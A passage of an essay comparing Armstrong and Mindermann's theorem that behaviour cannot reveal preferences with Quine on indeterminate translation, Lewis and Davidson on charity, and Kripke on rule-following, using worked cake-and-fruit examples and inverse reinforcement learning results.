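# Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem compared with Quine on translation and Kripke on rule-following

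## Why complete knowledge of behaviour does not reveal preferences

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want, instead of relying on programmers to write it down. Its main technical form, inverse reinforcement learning, uses a record of someone's behaviour to infer a reward function, a numerical statement of what that person wants. The approach is appealing because most people find it far easier to drive well than to write down everything that makes driving good.

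In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation is compatible with every possible reward function, so behaviour alone cannot reveal the person's preferences. They argued that this problem remains even if the learner favours simple explanations over complicated ones, which is enough to overcome most results of this kind.

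Philosophers had raised similar problems decades earlier. W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that several incompatible translations of an unknown language fit everything its speakers say and do. Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein in 1982, set out a sceptical argument that no fact about a person settles which arithmetical rule they follow. Philosophers have since developed replies to both arguments, and some of those replies look as though they might also work against the theorem. Whether they do depends on exactly what Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

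### Five explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann use three objects to describe a person. The policy specifies what the person would do in every situation. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between -1 and 1. The planner is the person's way of turning a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. A planner p and a reward function R form a compatible pair if p turns R into the observed policy π, so that p(R) = π.

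Armstrong and Mindermann also make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the person's whole policy. The observer can therefore predict every action and would learn nothing from watching further. The remaining task is to divide the policy into what the person wants and how the person goes about getting it.

Take someone who, offered cake and fruit, always takes cake. At least five pairs fit.

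| Pair | Cake | Fruit | What the planner does | What an assistant should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Cake |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks cake whatever the rewards are | Either |
| Anti-rational | -1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Fruit |
| Tempted | 0.2 | 0.6 | Adds 0.5 to the immediate treat, then picks the higher total | Fruit |
| Reversed | -0.2 | -0.6 | Flips the signs, then does what the tempted planner does | Cake |

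Most people would recognise the tempted pair from their own lives. The person would be better off with fruit (a reward of 0.6, against 0.2 for cake), but cake is within reach, so the planner adds 0.5 to it and cake wins by 0.7 to 0.6. The reversed pair changes the sign of both rewards and adjusts the planner to compensate, so cake still wins by 0.7 to 0.6.

Now suppose an assistant chooses on this person's behalf. It has no reason to copy the person's mistakes, so it should serve whatever the reward function ranks highest. If the tempted pair is right, it should serve fruit, and serving cake reduces the reward by 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4. If the reversed pair is right, it should serve cake, and serving fruit reduces the reward by -0.2 - (-0.6) = 0.4. A policy's regret is how much worse it does, by a given reward function, than the best available policy. The assistant risks a regret of 0.4 whichever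 it serves, and it cannot learn from anything the person does which pair is right.

A commenter on Armstrong's blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* suggests that an AI system might conclude that someone who drinks coffee every morning doesn't really want it and drinks it because of some limitation. By similar reasoning, the system might conclude that people want heroin, since those who try it behave as if they do, and that everyone who abstains is making a mistake. Each theory can predict behaviour perfectly if it is combined with a suitable account of human error.

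### The theorem and the regret bound

The first theorem generalises the table. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p exists with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. Behaviour therefore puts no constraint on the reward function, though it does constrain the planner a little by ruling out planners that could never produce π.

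Asking the person what they want would not help in this set-up. Speaking is an action, so the policy already includes every answer the person would give to every question. A planner can produce the statement "I wish I ate more fruit" whether or not the person means it.

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong gives an example that makes the result seem less like a trick. A simple agent presses one button repeatedly. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the agent switches to a second button, and pressing X again makes it switch back. That is the agent's entire algorithm. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case pressing X coerces it. It may want to press the second, in which case pressing X frees it. Or it may always do what it wants, and pressing X changes what that is. All three descriptions are natural, and knowing the full algorithm gives us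 no reason to prefer one.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat their result as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without some further premise. To ask how much an agent could lose through this ignorance, they draw on work by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that sees a possibly falsified version of its true reward. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads maximum. If any kind of falsification is possible, the robot can't know whether to distrust the reward it sees in the shower or the reward it would see for baking cakes instead.

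The argument sets each reward function beside its mirror image. Pick a reward function R and any policy the assistant might follow. Whatever the policy scores by R, it scores minus that by -R. Add its regret by R to its regret by -R and the policy's own score cancels, leaving the gap between the best and the worst scores that any policy could get by R. Call that gap D. Two numbers that sum to D can't both be smaller than D/2. So, choosing the R that makes D as large as possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy there is. (The rewards of Everitt and colleagues run from 0 to 1, so their mirror image of a reward r is 1 - r, but the idea is the same.)

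If the tempted reward function and its reversal are the only candidates, D is 0.4. An assistant that always serves fruit could have a regret of 0.4, and so could one that always serves cake. An assistant that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 0.2, half the maximum, whichever reward function is correct. No strategy guarantees a lower expected regret.

Because every reward function fits the observed policy, no amount of observation rules out any of the dangerous possibilities or changes the bound. But this is a worst-case bound, and it doesn't measure how likely the worst case is. Anyone with good grounds for thinking some reward functions more probable than others can hope to do much better.

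The NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted the work later in 2018 under the title *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and published the referees' reports. The third referee saw little new in this half of the paper, since the unknown planner plays the same role as the unknown corruption in the earlier theorem, and advised the authors to emphasise simplicity instead. That advice seems right, because the one-line proof uses an absurd planner, and a reader could reasonably dismiss the proof if simplicity ruled such planners out.

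### Older and milder ambiguities

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew long before 2018 that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function. Amin and Singh (2016) sorted the causes into two groups in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both are less serious than the cause described above.

Representational ambiguity comes mostly from the choice of units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change how an optimal agent behaves in any environment. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) create the same incentives. Amin and Singh handle this by rescaling every non-constant reward function to run from 0 to 1. They also count the constant reward function as a case of representational ambiguity, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that values everything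 equally.

Rescaling the rewards is harmless but helps little, as the cake example shows. It turns the reversed rewards (-0.2 and -0.6) into 1 for cake and 0 for fruit, which are the rational pair's rewards. It turns both the tempted and the anti-rational rewards into 0 for cake and 1 for fruit. So the five pairs still contain all three possible preferences between two things: cake over fruit, fruit over cake, and neither.

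Experimental ambiguity arises when the observer has seen too few environments to tell two reward functions apart, and it is resolved by observing more of them. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose any environment on a fixed set of states needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible.

Their proof depends on the assumption that the agent behaves optimally in each environment. This assumption fixes the planner, so each new choice narrows the set of possible rewards. If the planner is unknown, a new choice only extends the policy, and the one-line proof applies to the longer policy just as it did to the shorter one.

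The same division appears in recent work. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) assumes a particular planner, and under that assumption behaviour determines the reward function up to a "potential", a number attached to each state that shifts the score of every course of action from a given starting point by the same amount. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several studies in which modelling people's uncertainty or mistakes improved the inferred rewards. Those studies are compatible with the theorem because a model of people's mistakes is already a partial description of their planner.

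Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar remark about earlier experiments by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which simulated agents moved around a grid of vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. The program inferred the agents' tastes fairly well, but it included only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Even with this restriction, some of its findings took the form "either the agent is very noisy or it is naive about its own future temptations".

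### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

"No free lunch" theorems, which are common in the study of learning, show that no method beats any other without assumptions about the problem. The usual solution is to assume that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Armstrong at first thought the same assumption might work for preferences.

Testing it requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some given programming language, that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. A simplicity prior, the formal version of Occam's razor, gives shorter programs more weight.

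Some compatible pairs are degenerate, meaning that they fit the behaviour trivially. The indifferent pair, for example, does so by attributing no preferences to the person. According to Proposition 7 of the paper, three degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible. The proof starts with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, and constructs the degenerate pairs from it.

1. Apply its planner to its reward function. The result is the policy, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with one short added instruction.
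2. Wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy, and add a reward function that is zero everywhere. This is the indifferent pair.
3. Alternatively, turn the policy into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else, and add a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is the rational pair.
4. Put a minus sign in front of both parts of the rational pair. This is the anti-rational pair.

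Each step takes a few lines of code. Picking the highest-scoring action, for instance, takes little more than a loop and a comparison. So each degenerate pair is longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant c.

"She likes cake" looks like a good explanation of someone taking cake only because the example contains a single choice. The rational pair is degenerate when the same method is applied to her whole life. The reward function then gives the maximum reward every time she loses her keys or sends a drunken text message. Armstrong said in a short talk that the theory would be that every decision anyone ever makes is the best one available.

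Proposition 8 concerns the reversed pair (-p, -R). The planner -p flips the sign of a reward function and then does what p would do with the result, so -p applied to -R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Two minus signs turn either pair into the other, so their complexities differ by at most c. This holds for every compatible pair, including whichever one is correct.

A gap of "at most c" can still matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's weight, so a gap of ten bits, though tiny compared with the length of a program that describes a human being, gives odds of about a thousand to one. The propositions allow a gap of that size but don't determine which pair it would favour, and that could easily depend on the programming language.

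The choice of language also matters because someone could design one in which the correct human reward function is a single built-in command. Choosing the simplest explanation would then identify it at once, but the designer would have had to know the answer already. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the wrapping and sign-flipping steps add no more than c to a program's length, for a c that seems intuitively low. They give no number for c. The third NeurIPS referee, reading an earlier draft that stated the theorem differently, similarly complained that the constant had no upper limit and that the theorem meant less the larger the constant was. This is a small worry for everyday programming languages, since the steps are short in them.

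The degenerate pairs might be short but slow. The rational pair looks inefficient because its planner has to run the whole policy once for every available action. In the paper's appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider measures that penalise running time as well as length. The indifferent pair still does well on these measures, since its planner just runs the policy. For the other two pairs, they need an extra assumption, that the planner can read the reward function's source code. It can then detect that the reward function merely encodes the policy, and run the policy directly. They only sketch this proof. They also consider a rule that the planner and reward function should be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. They reply that one could satisfy this rule by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the rational pair in the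 other half, dividing the complexity as required.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a similar problem in physics by comparing general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence can distinguish the two theories, but physicists can use either one to make the same predictions. The choice between reward functions does matter for an assistant that acts on one, because two that predict the same behaviour can lead it to take opposite actions.

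### What remains a conjecture

None of this shows that the correct pair is complicated. Propositions 7 and 8 are consistent with the correct pair being the simplest one and the degenerate pairs being a few bits more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that any pair that matches human judgements about rationality is well above the minimum complexity, but they label this a conjecture (Conjecture 9). They offer three arguments for it.

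The first is that human irrationality is intricate. In one well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A correct pair would have to contain the size of that bias for each person and each kind of good, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the degenerate pairs, the person's shortfall from perfection is easy to describe because it is the same at every step, either zero or one point. This shows that the correct pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the comparison that matters is between the correct pair and the shortest description of the behaviour.

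Armstrong and Mindermann's second argument is that even someone who knows the whole policy must make many further choices to arrive at a particular planner-reward pair. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and some changed their minds when they heard arguments. The order of survey questions also changes what people report about their own values. This is decent evidence that no single division of the policy is privileged. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture, because if many pairs are acceptable to somebody, a simplicity prior only has to pick out the simplest of them.

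Armstrong's later post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* gives a better version of the argument, which is that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy does. Anyone who has the correct pair can compute both the policy and how far the person falls short in every situation, so the pair is at least as complex as those two combined. Either some short program derives the shortfalls from the policy, or the correct pair is substantially more complex than the policy. The third referee identified this as the assumption the paper most needed to defend, and raised its score after reading the authors' defence.

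The argument for the conjecture still isn't a proof. If human brains work by feeding something like a reward function into something like a planner, then the shortest description of human behaviour might contain both in a form that could be read off directly. The first referee objected that the paper made strong claims without human data. That objection applies to the conjecture, because how brains produce behaviour is an empirical question, but not to the theorems, which are mathematics.

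The third argument is that people have been trying to separate human preferences from human errors for thousands of years and have found no simple method. Economists' "revealed preference" approach, which infers preferences directly from choices, works only by assuming that people choose without error. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record only indicative, and even that may overstate its value as evidence. None of those thinkers had a complete policy to work from, so their failure is weak evidence about what someone with one could do.

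Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair and the degenerate pairs would still be about as simple as the correct one. Simplicity might then favour the correct pair by a few bits, which is a small margin on which to base an assistant's decisions.

### What has to be added

Still, people do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs that observation alone cannot supply, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. One example is the assumption that people choose the better option more often than the worse one and err only at random.

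A commenter on Armstrong's post thought a few obvious assumptions might be enough to infer a person's preferences from behaviour. The commenter had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning, when self-injury was equally possible, and this seemed enough to rule out every reward function that ranks the injury higher. Armstrong replied that each such fact excludes some reward functions but leaves a vast number, many of them simpler than the right one, and that anyone who collects enough of these facts has in effect written the right reward function by hand. The commenter was not persuaded, and Armstrong wanted to see the constraints written out before trusting them. Another reader had proposed requiring that the person's behaviour serve the reward function effectively, but then noticed that this tends to select reward functions for simple by-products of behaviour, such as increasing entropy.

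The sandwich is evidence against the gruesome reward functions only if making it was a success rather than a mistake, but an anti-rational planner would have made the same sandwich.

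## Quine's translator, and whether assuming rationality fixes preferences

When we watch someone make a sandwich, we conclude that they wanted a sandwich, not that they were trying to injure themselves and failed. We assume that other people mostly know what they are doing, and some philosophers of language have argued that we could not understand anyone without this assumption. Their argument began with a puzzle about translation.

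### The linguist and the rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter, which he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations and noting whether the speaker assents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example of a speaker who assents on seeing a rabbit of another colour and dissents on seeing an owl. Quine allowed the linguist only this kind of evidence because he thought there was nothing more to meaning than what people are disposed to say and do in observable circumstances.

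Suppose a second linguist suspects that these people think of the world as made of parts, and translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every assent fits both translations. The linguists can't settle the matter by pointing at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that gavagai. The question contains a native expression that the first linguist translates as "is the same as" and the second can translate as "is part of the same rabbit as", so a "yes" fits both translations.

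The choice between rabbits and rabbit parts never changes whether a sentence is true. Quine's broader argument concerns whole theories. Two theories can agree on everything observable and disagree elsewhere, so two linguists could attribute different theories to the same speaker. A native sentence would then be true in one linguist's translation manual and false in the other's.

Noam Chomsky objected that theories always go beyond their evidence. Physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about tables, and he saw no reason for linguists to conclude that there are no facts about meaning. Quine replied that accepting a complete theory of nature settles the facts about tables, but rival translation manuals still fit that theory. He concluded that no fact makes one manual right and the others wrong.

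Philosophers call a question underdetermined when the evidence doesn't settle it, and indeterminate when there is no fact to settle. There was a definite number of coins in Caesar's purse on a given morning, but nothing historians could find would settle what it was, so the question is underdetermined but not indeterminate.

George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains why Quine thought translation was different from the purse. For Quine, to say that "gavagai refers to rabbits" is just to adopt a manual that pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit", not to describe a hidden relation between a word and some animals. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, quotes Quine as saying that there is nothing to meanings "beyond what these fumbling procedures can come up with". Bostrom thought that nobody had yet given a good argument for or against the thesis.

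### How far the comparison goes

Quine's student Donald Davidson described a trade-off that looks a lot like the one in the theorem. If someone calls emeralds "blue", she may mean green and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. What she says depends on both her meanings and her beliefs, so an interpreter can change one and compensate by changing the other. In the same way, someone who takes cake may want cake and choose well, or want fruit and choose badly. Meaning corresponds to the reward function and belief to the planner.

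The theorem by itself establishes only underdetermination, meaning that an observer can't work out a person's reward function from their policy alone. It leaves open whether the person has a true reward function. To show indeterminacy, meaning that there is no fact about which reward function is the true one, we would need something like Quine's further premise that no facts beyond behaviour bear on the question. That premise seems hard to defend for preferences, since a brain might contain one mechanism that represents goals and another that makes plans.

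The stakes also differ. Davidson thought rival interpretations were as harmless as rival temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Centigrade is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody needs to ask which number is the real temperature. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that some critics doubted the indeterminacy was this superficial. Rescaling rewards is as harmless as changing temperature scales, but reversing them changes which dish an assistant should serve.

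Bostrom describes a program that translates German perfectly, except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would be very useful, because a secretary could cross out the extra words, so Bostrom argues that usefulness can't be what makes a translation correct. In the reversed pair, the planner plays the secretary's role, and the pair as a whole predicts behaviour perfectly. But an assistant acts on the reward function alone, which is like reading the program's output without the secretary's corrections.

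Quine's linguist has no reason to split up a manual in this way. Either manual works for conversation if the linguist sticks to it, and Quine was happy to choose between them on practical grounds. An assistant can't choose on those grounds, because in practice it has to decide which dish to serve.

Even harmless rescaling becomes a problem when an assistant serves two people. Suppose it can make only one dish for Ann and Ben. Ann gains 0.4 if it is fruit and Ben gains 0.3 if it is cake, so fruit gives the larger total gain. Doubling all of Ben's rewards would not change his behavior, but his gain from cake would then be 0.6, so the assistant should make cake.

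The orthodox view among economists is that interpersonal comparisons of utility have no empirical meaning and are therefore impossible. Christian List uses Quine to reassess this view in *Are interpersonal comparisons of utility indeterminate?* He agrees that even the strongest evidence leaves the comparisons underdetermined, and adds that they are indeterminate if we also deny that there is any truth of the matter. But he argues that we can still make them without being arbitrary, either by giving certain states of affairs a normative significance or by positing a fixed connection between utility and something observable. Either would be a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since no observation of the people being compared could establish it.

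### Davidson, Lewis and the principle of charity

Davidson found a way into the circle of meaning and belief by assuming that people are mostly rational and mostly right. This assumption is called the principle of charity. If a German speaker says "Es regnet" while rain is falling, the interpreter assumes that the speaker has noticed the rain, and from that infers what the words mean. Similarly, if a person chooses cake, we can assume that she chooses sensibly and infer that she likes it. Charity doesn't settle everything, though. Davidson himself thought that an interpreter could read the remark about emeralds either way.

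Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, extended the problem to desires. He imagines that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, including the charges of his particles and what he would do in other circumstances, and must work out from this what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and by what constraints, not proposing a method of investigation.

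Lewis listed six constraints, of which four mainly concern language and two bear directly on desire. The Rationalization Principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have had the highest expected utility of his options. Lewis's version of the Principle of Charity is that Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, which in practice means what we would believe and desire in his place. Lewis expected the objection that this is only our opinion, and replied by asking whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. He also allowed for differences in upbringing, such as whether Karl has learned to like raw eel.

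These principles rule out the anti-rational pair, because a person who always picks the worse option has no good reason for anything she does. They differ on the remaining pairs. The Rationalization Principle favours the rational pair. Extended to her whole life, that pair becomes the degenerate explanation, which implies that she wanted to lose her keys. Charity may favour the tempted pair, if we would want fruit in her place and know how hard it is to resist cake.

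Lewis accepted that different compromises between the constraints might be equally good, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to accept that two substantively different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He wrote that a proof of this would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that more constraints are needed. But Lewis called his view a credo, and someone building an AI system needs to know what the constraints are.

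In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later said that he had posed the problem in "an unduly individualistic way" by asking about Karl in isolation from others of his kind. But looking at other people does not get around the theorem, because an observer who knew everyone's policy could reverse everyone's reward function and adjust everyone's planner to match.

### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

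Lewis and Davidson both hoped that decision theory would make charity precise. They relied on Ethan Bolker's theorem about Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory. According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. An interpreter could then read the probabilities as beliefs and the utilities as desires.

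Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that assuming rationality doesn't fix the preferences of an ordinary agent, whom they call Karla. They say every existing version of decision theory faces at least one of three problems: underdetermination, inapplicability or inaccessibility.

Jeffrey's theory leaves Karla's probabilities and utilities underdetermined. Her preferences depend on the product of the two, and many different pairs have the same product. Someone who buys flood insurance may think a flood is fairly likely and fairly bad, or unlikely and terrible. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, two probability functions, p and q, fit Karla's preferences equally well but disagree about two sentences, s1 and s2. Their example gives only the probabilities. The utilities below are one way of completing it, with zero as the value of news that makes no difference to her.

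| | Probability of s1 | Utility of s1 | Product | Probability of s2 | Utility of s2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | -2 | -1.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| q | 0.4 | -3 | -1.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |

Suppose Karla holds a sentence true if she gives it a probability above 0.5. According to p, she holds s1 true but not s2, and according to q, the reverse. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should assign meanings that make the sentences she holds true come out true, as far as possible. But the interpreter doesn't know which sentences those are, and so can't apply the principle.

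The ambiguity could also mislead an assistant. Suppose it can accept a gamble with equal chances of s1 and s2, or decline and get something worth 0. With the utilities in the first row, the gamble is worth 0.5 × (-2) + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the assistant should accept. With those in the second row, the gamble is worth -0.5, so it should decline.

One way to avoid this is to place stronger requirements on preferences. Leonard Savage's theory does so and recovers a unique probability function, but no real person comes close to meeting its requirements. For every possible consequence, Savage's agent must have preferences about an act that produces that consequence whatever happens. If Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she must have preferences about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. Later work reduces the number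 of these acts to two, but this doesn't solve the problem if such acts are impossible.

Other theorists add information that behaviour doesn't supply, which leads to inaccessibility. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla is more confident in, without deriving them from her preferences. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can easily offer Karla a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice could reveal which of the two conditionals she prefers.

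Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't claim that no future theory could succeed, though they call the prospect "bleak". Their problem is in one way milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's. The two rows of the table differ on how bad s1 is, but in both rows s1 is bad and s2 is good, because the interpreter has already taken Karla's choices to match her preferences. They regard that step as at least arguable, but by the theorem it requires an assumption about her planner. So some of what Karla believes and wants is still undetermined even after the interpreter has assumed that she is rational.

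### Charity as a formula

Researchers in value learning have their own version of charity, called noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list it among the three most common models of how preferences lead to behaviour. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(beta × value), where beta measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the formula rearranges to:

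value of cake - value of fruit = (1/beta) × ln(probability of cake / probability of fruit)

Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit 73% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1. If beta is 1, cake is better by 1. If beta is -1, the person tends to pick the worse option, and fruit is better by 1. Watching more meals gives a more accurate estimate of the 73% but doesn't help determine the sign of beta. The charitable assumption is that beta is positive.

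Once we assume this, the exact value of beta matters little. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong positive value only rescales the inferred rewards. The paper excludes agents who never make mistakes, because the noise makes the rewards identifiable. If two people are equally reliable, the one who takes cake 99% of the time has a stronger preference for it than the one who takes it 73% of the time, but someone who always takes cake reveals only that they prefer it, not how strongly.

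Noisy rationality treats errors as random, so it misreads people whose errors are systematic. The tempted person from before would be better off with fruit by 0.4 but chooses as if cake were better by 0.1. If her beta is 10, she takes cake 73% of the time. A learner that knows her beta but not her weakness for cake concludes that cake is better for her by 0.1. More data only makes the learner more confident of this wrong answer, because temptation pushes her the same way at every meal, whereas random slips would average out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* cites 2015 work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that systematic errors can mislead the noisy model in this way.

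The calculation may give no sign that the model of behaviour is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model can still yield a well-defined reward function, which may not be the agent's.

### How wrong the model can be

In 2022 Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. But their analysis couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones, so in 2024 they measured the size of the error. Their scale runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

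Skalse and Abate's results are discouraging. They prove that a learner that is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future can't guarantee an error below 0.5, and two reward functions that far apart have very little in common.

For example, suppose a hotel guest values tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's, and we add to her reward function a bonus of 90 for checking in and a penalty of 100 for checking out the next day. These cancel for her, since 90 - 0.9 × 100 = 0, so her behavior doesn't change. But for a learner that values tomorrow's rewards at 0.91 of today's, the stay is worth 90 - 0.91 × 100 = -1. If the bonus and penalty were a million times larger, the learner would treat avoiding the stay as more important than anything else in the guest's life.

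This is a worst case, and few people's preferences are likely to contain enormous hotel bonuses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem. That restriction would be another assumption, and the remaining functions would have to include the true one.

They also prove that very similar behaviour can come from very different reward functions, but mistaking one for the other sometimes does little harm. With a beta of 1, someone who prefers cake by 0.01 takes it about 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers fruit by 0.01 takes cake about 49.75% of the time. Confusing the two counts as the largest possible error because the scale ignores how strong preferences are, even though an assistant that made this mistake would leave the person only 0.01 worse off.

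### Learning the biases instead

If the model of human error is wrong, the natural response is to learn the right one. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, and several recent projects have continued this work. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the theorem as the reason a method must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data. It does the latter, using supervised learning on a dataset of rewards, and aims to handle behaviour that is flawed in arbitrary ways. But someone has to supply those rewards, which for real people requires already knowing what some of them want.

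*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers people's biases, rather than their goals, from what they do. By the theorem, this needs an assumption about their goals, just as inferring goals needs an assumption about their biases. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, and allows for someone who is still learning. It still has to make assumptions about how people learn, though weaker ones than some earlier work made.

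A more cautious approach is to assume a limit on the size of people's mistakes without specifying what the mistakes are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers several people who may all be imperfect. For each person, it keeps every reward function under which their behaviour falls short of the best by no more than a given amount. In the cake example, a limit of 0.5 would keep the tempted pair's rewards, under which taking cake falls short by 0.4, and exclude the anti-rational pair's, under which it falls short by 1. A limit of 0.3 would exclude both. The method takes the limit as given, and no one can tell from the person's choices which limit is right.

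### Whether charity has to be built in

Philosophers who follow Lewis and Davidson on this point, called interpretationists, could reply that all of this misunderstands charity. In Lewis's view, common sense defines beliefs and desires, so something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to principles like Charity and Rationalization. The anti-rational pair would then not be a rival theory of what the person wants, because a reward function that she reliably acts against doesn't describe her desires at all.

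This is a good reply to someone who doubts that people have preferences. It explains why the gruesome theory of the sandwich seems confused as well as unlikely. It also suggests that some of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions are part of the meaning of "want".

A machine may still need them, just as a chess program needs the rule that bishops move diagonally even though that rule is part of what a bishop is. A learner that has only a policy and a preference for short programs has no concept of wanting, and it will count the anti-rational pair as one more that fits. Lewis's definition is also loose. The rational and tempted pairs both "more or less" conform to it, but they lead to different choices about what to serve. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would all interpret Karla charitably but each reach a different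 interpretation. Someone would have to decide whose charity the machine should use.

The machine could perhaps learn charity from people's judgements of one another's rationality, but it would first have to assume that those judgements are roughly right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proposes using the judgements people make about each other's irrationality, which often agree. Human writing is full of them, so a system trained on it would have many examples. But making these judgements is also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could have produced every one of them.

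## Kripke's sceptic, and whether dispositions fix preferences

If we can't trust people's judgements about each other without first assuming something about their rationality, we might hope to do better with a simpler case than preferences. Kripke considers a very simple one, in which someone adds two numbers.

### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you used to mean a different function, which Kripke calls quus: x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum you had done before fits both functions, so if you wanted to use the word as you did then, perhaps you should have said 5.

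Kripke thought the suggestion was crazy. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke requires the fact to pick out addition and not quus, and to show why 125 is the answer you ought to give. Having learned a general rule for adding doesn't meet the challenge, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule just as easily as "plus". Mental images and special feelings of meaning addition don't help either, because they also fit both functions.

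The same argument applies to desires, because a desire also divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A sceptic could suggest that someone who has always taken cake wants cake until her thousandth dinner party and fruit after that.

Kripke's sceptic allows you a perfect memory and every fact about your mind and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only behaviour, but all of it, including that you will say 125 and that the woman will take cake at her 1,001st party. The observer doesn't know whether you added 68 and 57 correctly or made a mistake in working out 68 quus 57.

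The two arguments allow different evidence, so they can support different conclusions. If the sceptic has really allowed every fact and none settles what you meant, then what you meant is indeterminate. The theorem shows only that the evidence it allows underdetermines an agent's preferences.

### Dispositions and their three problems

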